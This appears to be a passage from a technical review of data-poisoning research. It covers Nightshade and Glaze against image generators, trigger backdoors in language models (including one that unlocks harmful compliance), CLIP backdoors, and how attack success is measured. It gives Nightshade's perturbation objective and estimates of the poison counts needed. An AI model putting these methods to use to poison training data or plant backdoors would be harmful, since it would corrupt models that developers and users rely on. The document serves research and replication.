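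One possible reason is that 2,260 clean pairs is below the range of the plot, where the line may not hold. The attack could need some minimum number of poison samples no matter how little clean data there is. An extra 50 or 100 samples would matter a great deal at 2,260 clean pairs but would be hard to see on a plot that goes up to 2,000 samples. Another possibility is that each added LAION picture counteracted the poison less than each Conceptual Captions pair the model already had.

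Estimating how many poison samples an attack would need at web scale requires extrapolating far beyond the experiments. For an average concept with 986,000 related clean samples, the 2% rule gives about 20,000 poison samples, but this applies the rule to ten times more clean data than the largest amount tested. Scaling up from the from-scratch run, where 200 poison samples were more than enough against 2,260 clean ones, gives about 87,000, but this extends a single result more than 400-fold. The true number could be lower, because each additional clean image probably affects the model less as the dataset grows. It could also be higher, because poison samples resemble one another by design, and additional near-copies may have less and less effect.

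When Nightshade became public, Ben Zhao, who led the team, told MIT Technology Review that attackers would need thousands of poison samples to do real damage to larger, more powerful models, because those models train on billions of samples. By the 2% rule, "thousands" is right for a concept with 50,000 to 500,000 related clean samples. An average concept in LAION-Aesthetic would take tens of thousands. Gizmodo reported that an attack would take hundreds or, more likely, thousands of images, depending on the size of the model. Larger models usually train on more data, so the two explanations are easy to confuse, but the 2% experiment varied only the data.

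Getting 20,000 poisoned images into the training set next to captions about dogs would be harder than producing them. At 94 seconds per image, one graphics card could produce 20,000 in about 22 days and 87,000 in about 95. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), researchers looked for images in LAION-400M that had suitable captions and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy for a total of $1,000. They then simulated an attack with 1,000 replaced images, a twentieth of the number needed under the 2% rule.

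### The case for a fixed number

Research on language models seems at first to contradict this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, then a trigger string, then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

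The attack by Souly and colleagues worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. An increase of 50 means noticeable damage, and every model poisoned with 250 documents ended with an increase above 200.

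Model size and data grew together in the main runs, and larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. This test covers only a fourfold range of data for a given model, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack was similarly successful after the same number of poisoned examples.

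The result was soon used to support more general claims. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI as a whole, lists as a key finding that the effect of poisoning depends on the absolute number of samples, not the rate. Its evidence is the 250-document result, which is about backdoors in language models. Two sentences later, the survey discusses the cost of poisoning LAION-400M, so a reader could easily assume that 250 pictures would also be enough to poison an image generator.

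### Tests on CLIP

The closest image experiments use CLIP, which matches images to captions but doesn't generate images. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, pasted a small checkerboard patch onto training images and gave them captions for a label the attacker chose. The aim was to make the trained model assign that label to any image with the patch. They kept the number of poison samples fixed, varied the size of the training set, and trained eight models for each setting.

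Three hundred poison samples worked about equally well in sets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, although their share of the whole set fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 samples, the attack held up in sets of up to 1 million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. A fixed number of poison samples was therefore enough only above some threshold, below which even clean pictures without the patch could dilute the attack.

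In the reverse experiment, *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the overall poison share fixed and enlarged the data set. Success rose quickly as the number of poison samples grew and then flattened out. It would have stayed level if only the share mattered, so the result supports the idea that the number matters. A noisier data set needed more poison for the same effect.

The number of poisoned images required also differs between laboratories. Carlini and Terzis succeeded about 50% of the time with 300 patched images in the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. *CleanCLIP* (2023) reported a success rate of over 95% with only 75 in the same data set. The more successful attack had both a lower poison count and a lower poison share, so differences in the trigger, the training or the scoring must have mattered more than either.

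The simulated attack on the web-scale data set LAION-400M used 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the data, and succeeded 60% of the time in making CLIP mislabel one particular picture. This is impressive for such a small share, but the poison had almost no clean data to compete with, because the data set doesn't contain many correctly captioned copies of that picture.

### Why a secret trigger differs from a common word

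The formula for concept-level poison share helps reconcile these results. Ordinary documents practically never contain the attacker's trigger string, so *n_c* is close to zero and the share is close to 100%, whether there are 6 billion other tokens or 260 billion. Adding clean text lowers the overall share but not the concept-level share. The training data must still contain the trigger often enough for the model to learn what should follow it, and it makes sense that the number of examples this takes is roughly fixed.

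The word "dog" is different because a larger data set also contains more clean pictures of dogs. If a company doubles its training data with more of the same kind of web images, the number of clean dog pictures doubles too, and a fixed number of poison samples then makes up about half as large a share of the dog pictures as before.

This distinction is easy to miss in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger follows. The number of poisoned examples again determined the attack's success, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the clean examples they added were harmless instructions. The clean examples closest to the poison were harmful requests without a trigger, which the model should refuse. Every run had as many of these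 as poisoned examples, so poison made up 50% of the training examples about harmful requests.

Souly and colleagues varied unrelated clean data and found little effect, while Shan and colleagues varied related clean data and found a proportional effect, so both findings can be true. Souly and colleagues note that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that other behaviours might require different amounts of data. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training.

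Some evidence suggests that image generators, too, can learn something new from a fixed number of examples when nothing contradicts them. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) estimates how many pictures of a person or an art style a training set must contain before a generator can imitate it. For three text-to-image models trained on two large data sets, the estimates ranged from 200 to 600. The researchers compared concepts that already appeared in the data at different frequencies and did not retrain any model, so other differences between well-known and little-known people or artists may have influenced the estimates. Still, the results suggest that an attacker might teach a web-scale model an invented word by attaching it to a few hundred consistent pictures, whereas changing what the model draws for "dog" would mean overcoming nearly a million clean examples.

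A formula with two terms would fit most of these findings:

$$n_p \approx n_0 + k\,n_c$$

The first term, *n_0*, is the number of examples the model needs to learn the association, and the second is the extra poison needed to overcome clean data that contradicts it. For a secret trigger, only *n_0* remains. For a common word in a web-scale data set, the second term dominates, with *k* at about 0.02 if the Nightshade line holds at that scale. This formula is a hypothesis that no published study appears to have tested on an image generator. It would explain why the Nightshade line seems to underestimate the poison needed at 2,260 clean samples. It leaves out the dilution that Carlini and Terzis saw with 75 patched images, so it may need a small term for unrelated data.

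### When the damage is to overall quality

Attacks that aim to make a model worse at everything may follow another rule again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a fraction ε was corrupted, and compared each with a clean model of the same design, trained for the same number of tokens. They did not plant a trigger. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions, and found approximately

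$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

A simple argument predicts an exponent *a* of 2. The loss is flat at the clean model's optimum, so a small shift in the weights, proportional to the poison rate ε, raises the loss in proportion to ε². Doubling the poison rate would then quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues instead measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training length. Their theoretical explanation depends on rare, extreme examples carrying much of the useful signal in the data.

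With a fixed amount of training text, the poison rate and the number of poisoned examples rise together, so the fit alone can't show that the rate is the better predictor. But the outcome measured matters for image studies. Halder and colleagues tested their models on inputs that the clean text covers, just as clean pictures cover ordinary prompts for a dog, whereas a backdoor study tests inputs that the clean data doesn't include. The 250-document result is weak support for claims about general quality loss, including claims based on the experiments in which Shan and colleagues poisoned hundreds of concepts at once and poison made up a large part of the update.

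## When attacker and trainer share a model and a training recipe

A count of poison samples applies across models only if each sample has about the same effect on all of them. This is reasonable to assume for mismatched captions, because any image encoder will represent a picture of a cat as a cat. An encoder will represent a perturbed photograph of a dog as a cat only if the altered pixels affect it as the attacker intended. Shan and colleagues ran most of their tests with poison made for the exact model under attack, so their sample counts apply to an attacker who guessed the model correctly.

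### How to make a perturbed poison sample

The attacker starts with a pool of ordinary captioned photographs and an open image generator. To attack "dog", Shan and colleagues use the generator's text encoder to compute the cosine similarity between the word and each caption, and keep the 5,000 closest captions. They draw the poison captions from these at random so that a defender who repeats the procedure won't get the same set. The photographs come from the part of LAION-5B outside LAION-Aesthetic, so the checkpoints had probably not been trained on them.

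The generator then draws "a photo of cat" once for every poison sample. Each of these pictures is the anchor for one photograph, so 100 poison samples imitate 100 different cats. Finally, an optimiser changes the pixels of each photograph to minimise

$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\cdot\max\left(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\right)$$

Here *x* is the photograph of a dog, cropped to 512 by 512 pixels, and δ is the change to its pixels. *F* is the generator's image encoder, and *x_a* is the anchor picture of a cat. The first term is the squared distance between the encoder's outputs for the altered photograph and the anchor picture.

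The second term keeps the change hard to see. It uses LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing their features in a separate neural network. The term is zero while the change stays within the limit *p*, set to 0.07, and grows beyond it at a rate set by the weight α. Because this is a penalty rather than a strict cap, the change can exceed the limit slightly if that brings the features much closer together. Shan and colleagues ran Adam, a standard optimiser, for 500 steps on each image.

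### What the attacker has to know

The attack relies on a particular model at every step, using its text encoder to rank the captions, its generator to draw the anchors, and its image encoder to guide the changes to the pixels. The image encoder matters most, because the denoiser trains on its output. If the altered pixels don't affect the output of the trainer's encoder, the poison sample is an accurately captioned photograph of a dog, and training on it helps the model.

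In their threat model, Shan and colleagues give the attacker an open generator but no access to the trainer's. Their main tests give the attacker more access. For the three checkpoints, the attacker makes the poison with the same public checkpoint that the trainer will update. This is realistic when a company adapts Stable Diffusion, since anyone can download it. In the from-scratch arm, the attacker has a clean version of the victim model, which no outsider could have before the company had trained it.

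How much this assumption helps the attacker depends on which parts the company builds itself. If the company trains a new denoiser around a published image encoder, the attacker can obtain *F* in advance. If it trains its own encoder and keeps it private, the attacker has to make the poison with another model and hope the poison transfers to the company's.

Poison can fail to transfer because a perturbation aimed at one kind of encoder may hardly affect another. Shan and colleagues tried to filter out poison with an alignment model, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 89% of mismatched-caption poison but only 47% of Nightshade samples. They conclude that the perturbation has little effect on the alignment model's features, which helps Nightshade get past the filter. They suggest this is because an alignment model learns to match pictures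 with text, while a generator's encoder learns to preserve the detail needed to rebuild the picture.

### Transfer between four generators

Shan and colleagues tested transfer by making poison with each of their four models and using it against all four. The table gives the attack success rates, measured with CLIP, for 200 poison samples per concept.

| Attacker's model | Victim: from-scratch model | Victim: Stable Diffusion 2 | Victim: SDXL | Victim: DeepFloyd |
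|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | **96%** | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | **87%** | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | **91%** | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | **90%** |

The attack succeeded 87 to 96% of the time for matched pairs (in bold) and 72 to 90% for mismatched pairs. This is good evidence that the perturbations transfer between these models. If they hadn't, the trainer would in effect have received 200 extra photographs of dogs with accurate captions, and the attack's success rate should have stayed near the clean models' level of under 8%.

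The high dose of 200 samples hides some of the effect of a mismatch, though. Nightshade reached 70 to 80% with 50 samples against a matched model, and five of the 12 mismatched pairs scored in that range with 200. An attacker who uses the wrong model may therefore need up to about four times as much poison for the same effect. The 2% rule also seems to come from the matched case, so an outsider would probably need more. A transfer test at 25, 50 and 100 samples would measure the difference directly.

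Poison made with SDXL transferred best, with an average success rate of 88% against the other three models. Poison made with the small from-scratch model averaged 76%. Shan and colleagues think SDXL's features generalise better because it is a stronger model. If so, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model should use the strongest open model available.

A five-point gap between two cells in the table is weak evidence that one model resists the attack better than another. The table gives 91% for SDXL attacked with its own poison, but a separate test in the same paper gives 96% at the same dose, possibly because the two tests used different concepts.

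The models in the table differ in architecture and original training data but have much else in common. All four date from 2022 and 2023, and three use the latent diffusion design. Rombach and Blattmann, who helped invent that design, also worked on SDXL. The four models' encoders may therefore resemble one another more than they resemble newer generators' encoders, so the 72% isn't a safe lower bound for newer models.

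DeepFloyd is the exception, and its results are harder to explain. It generates pixels directly, without a latent encoder like Stable Diffusion's. Shan and colleagues don't specify in their main text which DeepFloyd features they used as *F*, or why a picture altered to mislead Stable Diffusion's encoder should also mislead a model that trains on pixels. Yet poison from the other models succeeded against DeepFloyd 79 to 90% of the time. Another team should repeat this part of the experiment first, because the usual account of how Nightshade works doesn't obviously predict the result.

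The same team also made all the poison and trained all the victim models. An outside attacker doesn't control the trainer's learning rate, software or image processing, and the transfer table doesn't measure how much these matter.

### The same pictures under another training script

The clearest evidence that the training recipe matters comes from Glaze, a style-protection tool. Like Nightshade, Glaze targets the image encoder, and the two tools share several developers. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that Glaze protected artists much less well than its developers had reported, even before the researchers tried to defeat it.

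Hönig and colleagues discussed the discrepancy with the Glaze team and traced it to small differences between the two groups' fine-tuning scripts. Hönig's group had used a standard Hugging Face script, and the Glaze team shared the script from its own evaluation. Hönig and colleagues then used both scripts to imitate one contemporary artist from Glaze-protected pictures. The protection worked against the Glaze team's script but was much weaker against the standard one. The standard script also produced better imitations from unprotected pictures, so it may simply have been better at learning a style.

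This direct comparison consists of example images, without a success rate for each script. The numerical evidence comes from comparing two separate evaluations. In the later study, human raters preferred the imitation trained on Glaze-protected art to one trained on unprotected art 30% of the time, where 50% would mean that the protection had no effect. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original evaluation implies at most 10%, because the protected version should win only if it succeeds, which happened in 6% of cases, or if the unprotected version fails, which happened in 4%.

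The 10% limit depends on raters always preferring a successful imitation to a failed one. Raters in the later study also judged which picture looked better, regardless of style, and the study used a different set of artists. Part of the rise from 10% to 30% could therefore come from the change in measurement.

According to Hönig and colleagues, the two scripts differed mainly in their software library, model and hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The standard script fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model evaluated in the Glaze paper. Because the model and the settings changed together, we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the loss of protection.

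This evidence concerns style protection, where every training picture is altered, not the poisoning of a base model. A more effective training script could weaken Nightshade if the model learns the visible dog despite the perturbation, or strengthen it if the model learns more from each rare sample. Still, the Glaze result is a good reason to test Nightshade with a training script that its developers didn't choose.

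The Glaze team's public reply focused on another finding by Hönig and colleagues, that "noisy upscaling" removes much of the protection. This method adds random noise to a picture and restores it with a diffusion model. The Glaze team confirmed a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but argued that the process also destroys details of the artist's style, especially in faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures. They then released version 2.1, which was meant to resist the method. Hönig and colleagues accept that 2.1 targets the methods they studied, but point out that art published with older versions remains vulnerable.

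The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise keep offline. The Glaze team compares the tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It expects artists to update their protection as attacks appear.

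Neither the reply nor the Glaze team's list of known attacks addresses the fine-tuning script. The list includes noisy upscaling and an earlier method called IMPRESS, both of which clean the pictures before training. Version 2.1 may hold up better under a standard script, but the reply reports no test of this.

The exchange produced a second example of how much an implementation can matter. The Glaze team first tested noisy upscaling with its own version of the method. It later received the original code, which produced better images. If the team had tested only its own version, it would have underestimated the attack.

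### Nightshade inside a LoRA add-on

Another group, Chen and colleagues, later tested Nightshade as one of seven baselines for their own attack, which hides a function in a LoRA add-on. Nightshade made the word "sexy" add a phishing address to the picture 0% of the time, and made "sportswear" produce a Nike logo 6% of the time. In two scenarios where a secret key was supposed to unlock gory or sexual images, it succeeded 0% and 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded in 87 to 97% of cases.

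Even the 6% probably isn't an effect of the poison. In the study's summary of unpoisoned results, clean LoRA add-ons produced the logo 4% of the time. In a separate test with no add-on, the base model produced the logo in 13.8% of pictures for "sportswear".

These figures are far worse than Nightshade's original results, but the set-up made a strong result unlikely. Each baseline trained a LoRA add-on on 50 images, of which 10 were poisoned. Chen and colleagues point out that this is a high share, but Shan and colleagues used 50 poisoned samples to get their 70 to 80%. With LoRA, the poison can also change far fewer weights.

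The goals also differ. Two of the four scenarios are backdoors, and the phishing attack requires a legible web address. If a prompt for sportswear produced a picture of a handbag, Shan and colleagues would count it as a success, but Chen and colleagues would count it as a failure.

The control condition suggests that the problem wasn't specific to Nightshade. Ordinary LoRA training on poisoned images scored between 0 and about 1% in the three scenarios Chen and colleagues report it for, and none of the seven baselines scored above 7.4% in any scenario. Chen and colleagues say that most existing attacks, including Nightshade, target full fine-tuning on large data sets and are "not directly comparable" to the LoRA setting. The zeros are therefore good evidence that many attacks fail under small-scale LoRA training in these four tasks, but almost no evidence about base models.

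The group's own attack provides the most useful result for judging training recipes. When they varied the LoRA rank, which determines how many weights the add-on has, the success rate for the phishing task rose from almost 0% at rank 4 to over 95% at rank 32. Success also rose from under 30% to nearly 100% as the number of training samples grew from 5 to 15. The attacker chooses both in this study, but in a data poisoning attack the victim would choose the rank. A test at a single rank could then make the poison look either harmless or highly effective.

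### An encoder attack under textual inversion

Textual inversion changes even less of the generator than LoRA does. The user supplies a few pictures of an object, and training adjusts only the vector for one new word, leaving every weight in the generator fixed. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, tested six kinds of poison against this technique. They didn't test Nightshade, but they class it as an encoder attack, the same family as EA, one of the six. EA alters a picture until the encoder's output resembles that of an unrelated target image, an objective that is also the first term in Nightshade's formula.

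Styborski and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on objects from a public collection and used the image model DINOv2 to measure how closely the generated pictures resembled the real objects. Clean training pictures gave an average similarity of 0.46. Poisoning the pictures with EA reduced it to 0.10. Compressing the poisoned pictures as JPEGs before training raised it to 0.33. The group's full defence, which also trains only at higher noise levels and ignores errors in the background, restored it to 0.46.

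They also varied the ordinary training settings on a smaller set of ten objects, combining three learning rates, three schedules for lowering the rate and three training lengths. Across the 27 combinations, similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.51 with clean pictures and never rose above 0.11 with EA. None of these routine changes to the recipe made training with EA work, in contrast to what Hönig and colleagues found for Glaze.

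The contrast may arise because textual inversion can adjust only one vector, so the denoiser can't learn to discount the perturbation. Full fine-tuning gives the model more ways to adapt. The perturbations also differ. Glaze limits visible change with LPIPS, while Styborski and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by up to 16 steps on a 256-step scale.

The kind of poison also affects which settings matter. Styborski and colleagues restricted training to noise levels of 600 and above on a scale of 1,000. This change alone raised similarity from 0.10 to 0.25 against a poison designed to maximise the denoiser's error, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 against EA. A setting that has little effect alone can still matter in combination with another. After JPEG compression, the same restriction raised similarity against EA from 0.33 to 0.44.

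Like Nightshade, EA misleads the image encoder, but its task was much easier in other respects. All the training pictures carried EA's perturbation, and the attacker and the trainer used the same model. The target was a single high-contrast pattern. EA succeeded if it stopped the model from learning a new object, whereas Nightshade has to change what the model generates for a word it has already learned. EA's stability across 27 settings is some evidence that encoder attacks don't depend on one favorable learning rate, but it can't support any particular estimate of how many samples Nightshade needs.

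### Independent replication on a base model

None of these three groups trained a base model on Nightshade poison, from scratch or by continued training, so none independently replicated the original result. The 2025 study of smoother image encoders used the official Nightshade code but its own CLIP threshold, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the original ones either.

Anyone attempting a replication would have to guess the size of the caption pool, as well as the missing learning rate and number of passes for the checkpoint updates. In describing the method, Shan and colleagues keep the 5,000 captions closest to the target word, but in describing the experiment, they give 5,000 as the size of the whole pool, chosen at random from LAION-5B. A random pool of that size would contain only about eight pictures related to an average concept, assuming concepts are as frequent as in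 LAION-Aesthetic. That isn't enough for even 50 poison samples, so the pool was presumably larger or specific to each concept. The choice of pool matters because captions that centre on the target word are supposed to help make the poison strong.

Hönig and colleagues faced a more serious version of this problem with Glaze. Its developers shared their fine-tuning script but could not share Glaze's code, so the group had to run the published Windows application.

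A replication should vary the attacker's model and the trainer's recipe separately. The attacker could perturb one set of poison images with the victim's own encoder and another with a newer, unrelated one. Each set would go into two training runs, one with the original settings and one with a standard script chosen by people who had no part in designing the attack. Both recipes should also be run on mismatched-caption poison, which needs no particular encoder. If the new recipe weakened both kinds of poison equally, the model would probably be learning less from rare examples in general. If it weakened only the perturbed poison, the original success would have depended on how the first team processed its images or trained its models.

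## Measuring success with CLIP and with human raters

An attack's measured success rate depends on how the images are judged, so two laboratories could train identical poisoned models and report different rates. Poisoning studies mostly use CLIP, human raters or a statistical comparison with real photographs. Papers also use "CLIP score" for two different quantities, and an attack that looks strong on one can look weak on the other.

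### The formulas

The CLIP alignment score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector *v_x* for a picture *x* and its vector *c_y* for a text *y*, both scaled to length 1:

$$s(x,y)=\cos(v_x,c_y)=v_x\cdot c_y$$

The common version, CLIPScore, multiplies the cosine by 100 and replaces negative values with zero (*PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit*, 2024). In practice, scores fall within a narrow range. Using 20,000 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, Shan and colleagues measured an average of 0.33 for the clean SDXL model and 0.20 for a model that outputs only random noise, so a difference of a few hundredths is large.

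Zero-shot classification, CLIP's way of choosing from a fixed list, assigns the picture whichever of *K* labels has the highest cosine:

$$\hat{k}(x)=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\cos(v_x,c_k)$$

In Nightshade's case, the attack success rate over *N* generated pictures is the share with any label other than the target:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{CLIP}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{k}(x_i)\neq\text{target}\right]$$

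Suppose a blurred picture scores 0.22 for "dog", 0.21 for "cat" and less for everything else. The classifier labels it a dog, just as it would a sharp photograph that scores 0.31. But the blurred picture fails the alignment threshold of 0.25 applied in the 2025 study that reused Nightshade's code. A picture of a shaggy dog that scores 0.27 for "dog" and 0.28 for "bear" would pass that threshold, but the classifier would not label it a dog.

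FID relies on a separate network that turns every picture into a vector. The formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the vectors for the real set (*r*) and the generated set (*g*):

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The FID formula doesn't use captions, so a model that drew cats for every dog prompt and dogs for every cat prompt would keep almost the same FID if the two prompts were equally common. FID is therefore nearly useless for detecting one corrupted word, though it is useful for detecting general damage.

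FID also needs many pictures for a reliable estimate, as *EMoE* (2025) points out, and small samples push it upward. Shan and colleagues got an FID of 15.0 for clean SDXL using 20,000 generated pictures, while Wu and colleagues got 40.40 for clean Stable Diffusion 2 using 2,000. Some of that gap probably comes from sample size, so an FID from one poisoning study is comparable only with the clean baseline in the same study.

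Human ratings become a success rate through a cut-off. If *M* ratings *r_j* run from 1 ("not accurate at all") to 5 ("very accurate"), Nightshade's rule is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{human}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[r_j\leq 2\right]$$

Pictures with the middle rating count as failures for the attacker under this rule. Moving the cut-off up by one would raise the success rate without changing the pictures.

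### A redirected word or a ruined picture

Nightshade's classifier chooses from 91 labels for objects and 30 for art styles. If the poison damaged a model so badly that its pictures no longer depended on the prompt, and the classifier picked labels at random, the success rate would be 90/91 (98.9%) for an object and 29/30 (96.7%) for a style.

This holds even if the labels aren't random. If the classifier called every ruined picture a blender, the attack on "blender" would score 0% and the attacks on the other 90 objects would score 100%, which again averages 98.9%. Over all 121 concepts, the average would be 98.3%. Nightshade's best results, such as 96% with 200 perturbed samples, are close to what a model would score if it ignored the prompt, so the success rate can't show whether "dog" now means "cat" or no longer means anything.

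Three possible outputs for a dog prompt, in an attack meant to produce cats, show how the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | A well-drawn cat | An incoherent blur | A dog with six legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures not labelled "dog" (Nightshade's rule) | Success | Almost always success | Usually failure |
| Share of pictures labelled "cat" | Success | Rarely success | Failure |
| Share of low human ratings for accuracy | Success | Success | Depends on the rater |

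Shan and colleagues offer other evidence that the attack redirects words. In their pictures for eight poisoned concepts, SDXL draws the destination concept once it has trained on 100 or more samples. They also plot cross-attention maps, which highlight the part of a picture that the model associates with a word. The map for "hat" outlined a hat in a clean Stable Diffusion 2 model, but after 200 poison samples it outlined a banana, the destination concept. The map for "handbag" likewise outlined a fork after poisoning.

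General collapse is an unlikely explanation for the main results, because a separate test found that the poisoned model could still draw other things. After SDXL trained on 200 poison samples aimed at a single concept, prompts for that concept failed 96% of the time, but prompts for words far from it in meaning failed only 5% of the time. The evidence shows that redirection happens, but not how often images for the poisoned word depict the destination concept and how often they are merely spoiled.

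The share of pictures prompted with "dog" that the classifier labelled "cat" would measure redirection directly, and calculating it would take almost no extra work. Shan and colleagues drew each destination concept from the same list as the targets, so "cat" was already among the classifier's options. A model that ignored its prompts would score only about 1%. Without this figure, the published rate is best read as an upper limit on redirection and a lower limit on failure to produce the target. If the classifier rarely mistakes a cat for a dog, no more than 96% of the pictures can show the destination. At least about 96% fail to show a dog, and an unknown number of the rest are too malformed to use.

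Wu and colleagues needed a stricter measure because their attack succeeds only if a particular hateful meme appears. They used BLIP, another model that embeds pictures and text, to compare each generated picture *x_k* with the meme *i_t*, and averaged the result over *m* pictures:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos\left(E(x_k),E(i_t)\right)$$

Here *E* is BLIP's image encoder. Random noise would score badly on this measure but very well on Nightshade's. Wu and colleagues also report, as supporting measures, how well the pictures match the prompt and whether BLIP still recognises the prompted animal in them.

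Wu and colleagues' main measure has weaknesses. They used BLIP both to select the poison images, all of which had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the meme, and to measure the results. They got similar results when they measured with CLIP instead, which makes this less worrying. An average also doesn't show how similarity varies between pictures. The same value could come from 100 pictures that all vaguely resemble the meme or from a mixture of close copies and ordinary cats.

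### What the 185 raters add

Shan and colleagues recruited raters on Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. They accepted only English speakers who had completed at least 100 surveys with an approval rate above 99%, and paid them $15 an hour. Each person rated 20 randomly selected pictures, for a total of 3,700 ratings.

The 3,700 human ratings are a reasonable number for an overall average but very few for any single case. Spread evenly over 121 concepts and four models, they come to about 7.6 for each combination. The study also tested both mismatched-caption and perturbed poison at several doses. With four doses of each, there would be less than one rating on average for each concept, model, kind of poison and dose. The human results therefore can't show which words are easy to corrupt.

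Success rates from human raters exceeded those from CLIP most clearly for the from-scratch model, at 82% against 77% with 500 mismatched samples and 98% against 92% with 1,000. If the ratings were spread evenly over eight conditions per model, each human rate would be based on about 116 ratings, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points at 82% and between two and three at 98%. Chance could explain the first gap but probably not the second, and Shan and colleagues say that human raters generally gave higher success scores than CLIP.

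One reason may be that the classifier has to choose a label from the list, however bad the picture is, while a person can reject the picture. Shan and colleagues show a six-legged "dog" and a misshapen "car" that CLIP still classified as the target concept.

They also asked participants whether the pictures CLIP had classified as correct were usable. Only 40% were usable after 25 perturbed samples, and 20% after 50. At 50 samples, the attack's success rate was 70 to 80%, so CLIP classified 20 to 30% of the pictures as correct. If a fifth of those were usable, only 4 to 6% of all the pictures would have been usable to someone who wanted a dog. By this standard, the CLIP rate considerably understates the damage.

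Another possible reason is that people are stricter about all generated pictures, poisoned or not. In the text of the paper, Shan and colleagues give a clean baseline of under 8% failures for the classifier, but none for the human ratings of accuracy or usability. Some of the 82% may therefore be pictures that raters would also have rejected from a clean model.

*Glaze* gives evidence that human raters can report a high failure rate even when the art is unprotected. Artists judged imitations of an artist's style, including some from models trained on unprotected art, which should have succeeded. With Stable Diffusion, artists judged 4.6% of these unprotected imitations to be failures, compared with 2.4% according to a CLIP-based measure. With DALL·E-m, a weaker generator, the figures were 31.9% and 6.4%. DALL·E-m produced poorer pictures, which raised the artists' failure rate much more than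 the CLIP-based one.

Human raters might also have rejected many clean pictures from Nightshade's from-scratch model, which was trained on only 1 million pairs. If they would have rejected 20%, the poison would account for 62 points of the 82%, which is still a large effect. The results for the three finished checkpoints are consistent with this explanation, since those models draw better pictures, and CLIP and the human raters gave the same success rate of 85% with 750 mismatched samples. But that is only one comparison, and the baseline would have been easy to measure. A quarter of the 3,700 ratings would have been enough to estimate each clean model's failure rate to within about five percentage points.

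### The dispute over artistic style

Judging whether a picture imitates a particular painter is harder than judging whether it contains a dog. *Glaze* used both artists and CLIP to judge imitations. The artists saw four imitations beside four of the painter's own works and rated how well the protection had worked. At least ten artists judged each attempt. The CLIP measure, called genre shift, counted an imitation as a failure if the painter's genre was missing from CLIP's top three guesses out of 40.

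The two measures agreed closely when Glaze protected the work of living artists and the imitator used Stable Diffusion. Artists called the protection successful 94.3% of the time, and CLIP found a shift in genre 96.4% of the time. *Glaze* still treats the CLIP measure as a supplement, because that measure detects only changes as large as a genre and cannot detect poor image quality.

Later in 2023, another group published *IMPRESS*, a method that tries to remove Glaze's perturbation before training. Its evaluation used two automatic classifiers, one built on CLIP and the other on a diffusion model. An imitation counted as successful if the painter's genre was among the classifier's top three predictions. With the CLIP classifier, the success rate was 90.8% for clean training art, 42.5% for art protected by Glaze, and 87.0% for protected art treated with IMPRESS. With the diffusion classifier,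 the rates were 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%. By these measures, IMPRESS undid most of Glaze's protection.

The Glaze team objected to measuring success with CLIP. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued that removing the perturbation often spoils the picture and that CLIP doesn't detect the damage. CLIP still classifies a very poor cubist painting as cubism, although nobody would accept it as a successful imitation. The team said it had stopped using this measure in October 2023, when it released version 1.1 of Glaze.

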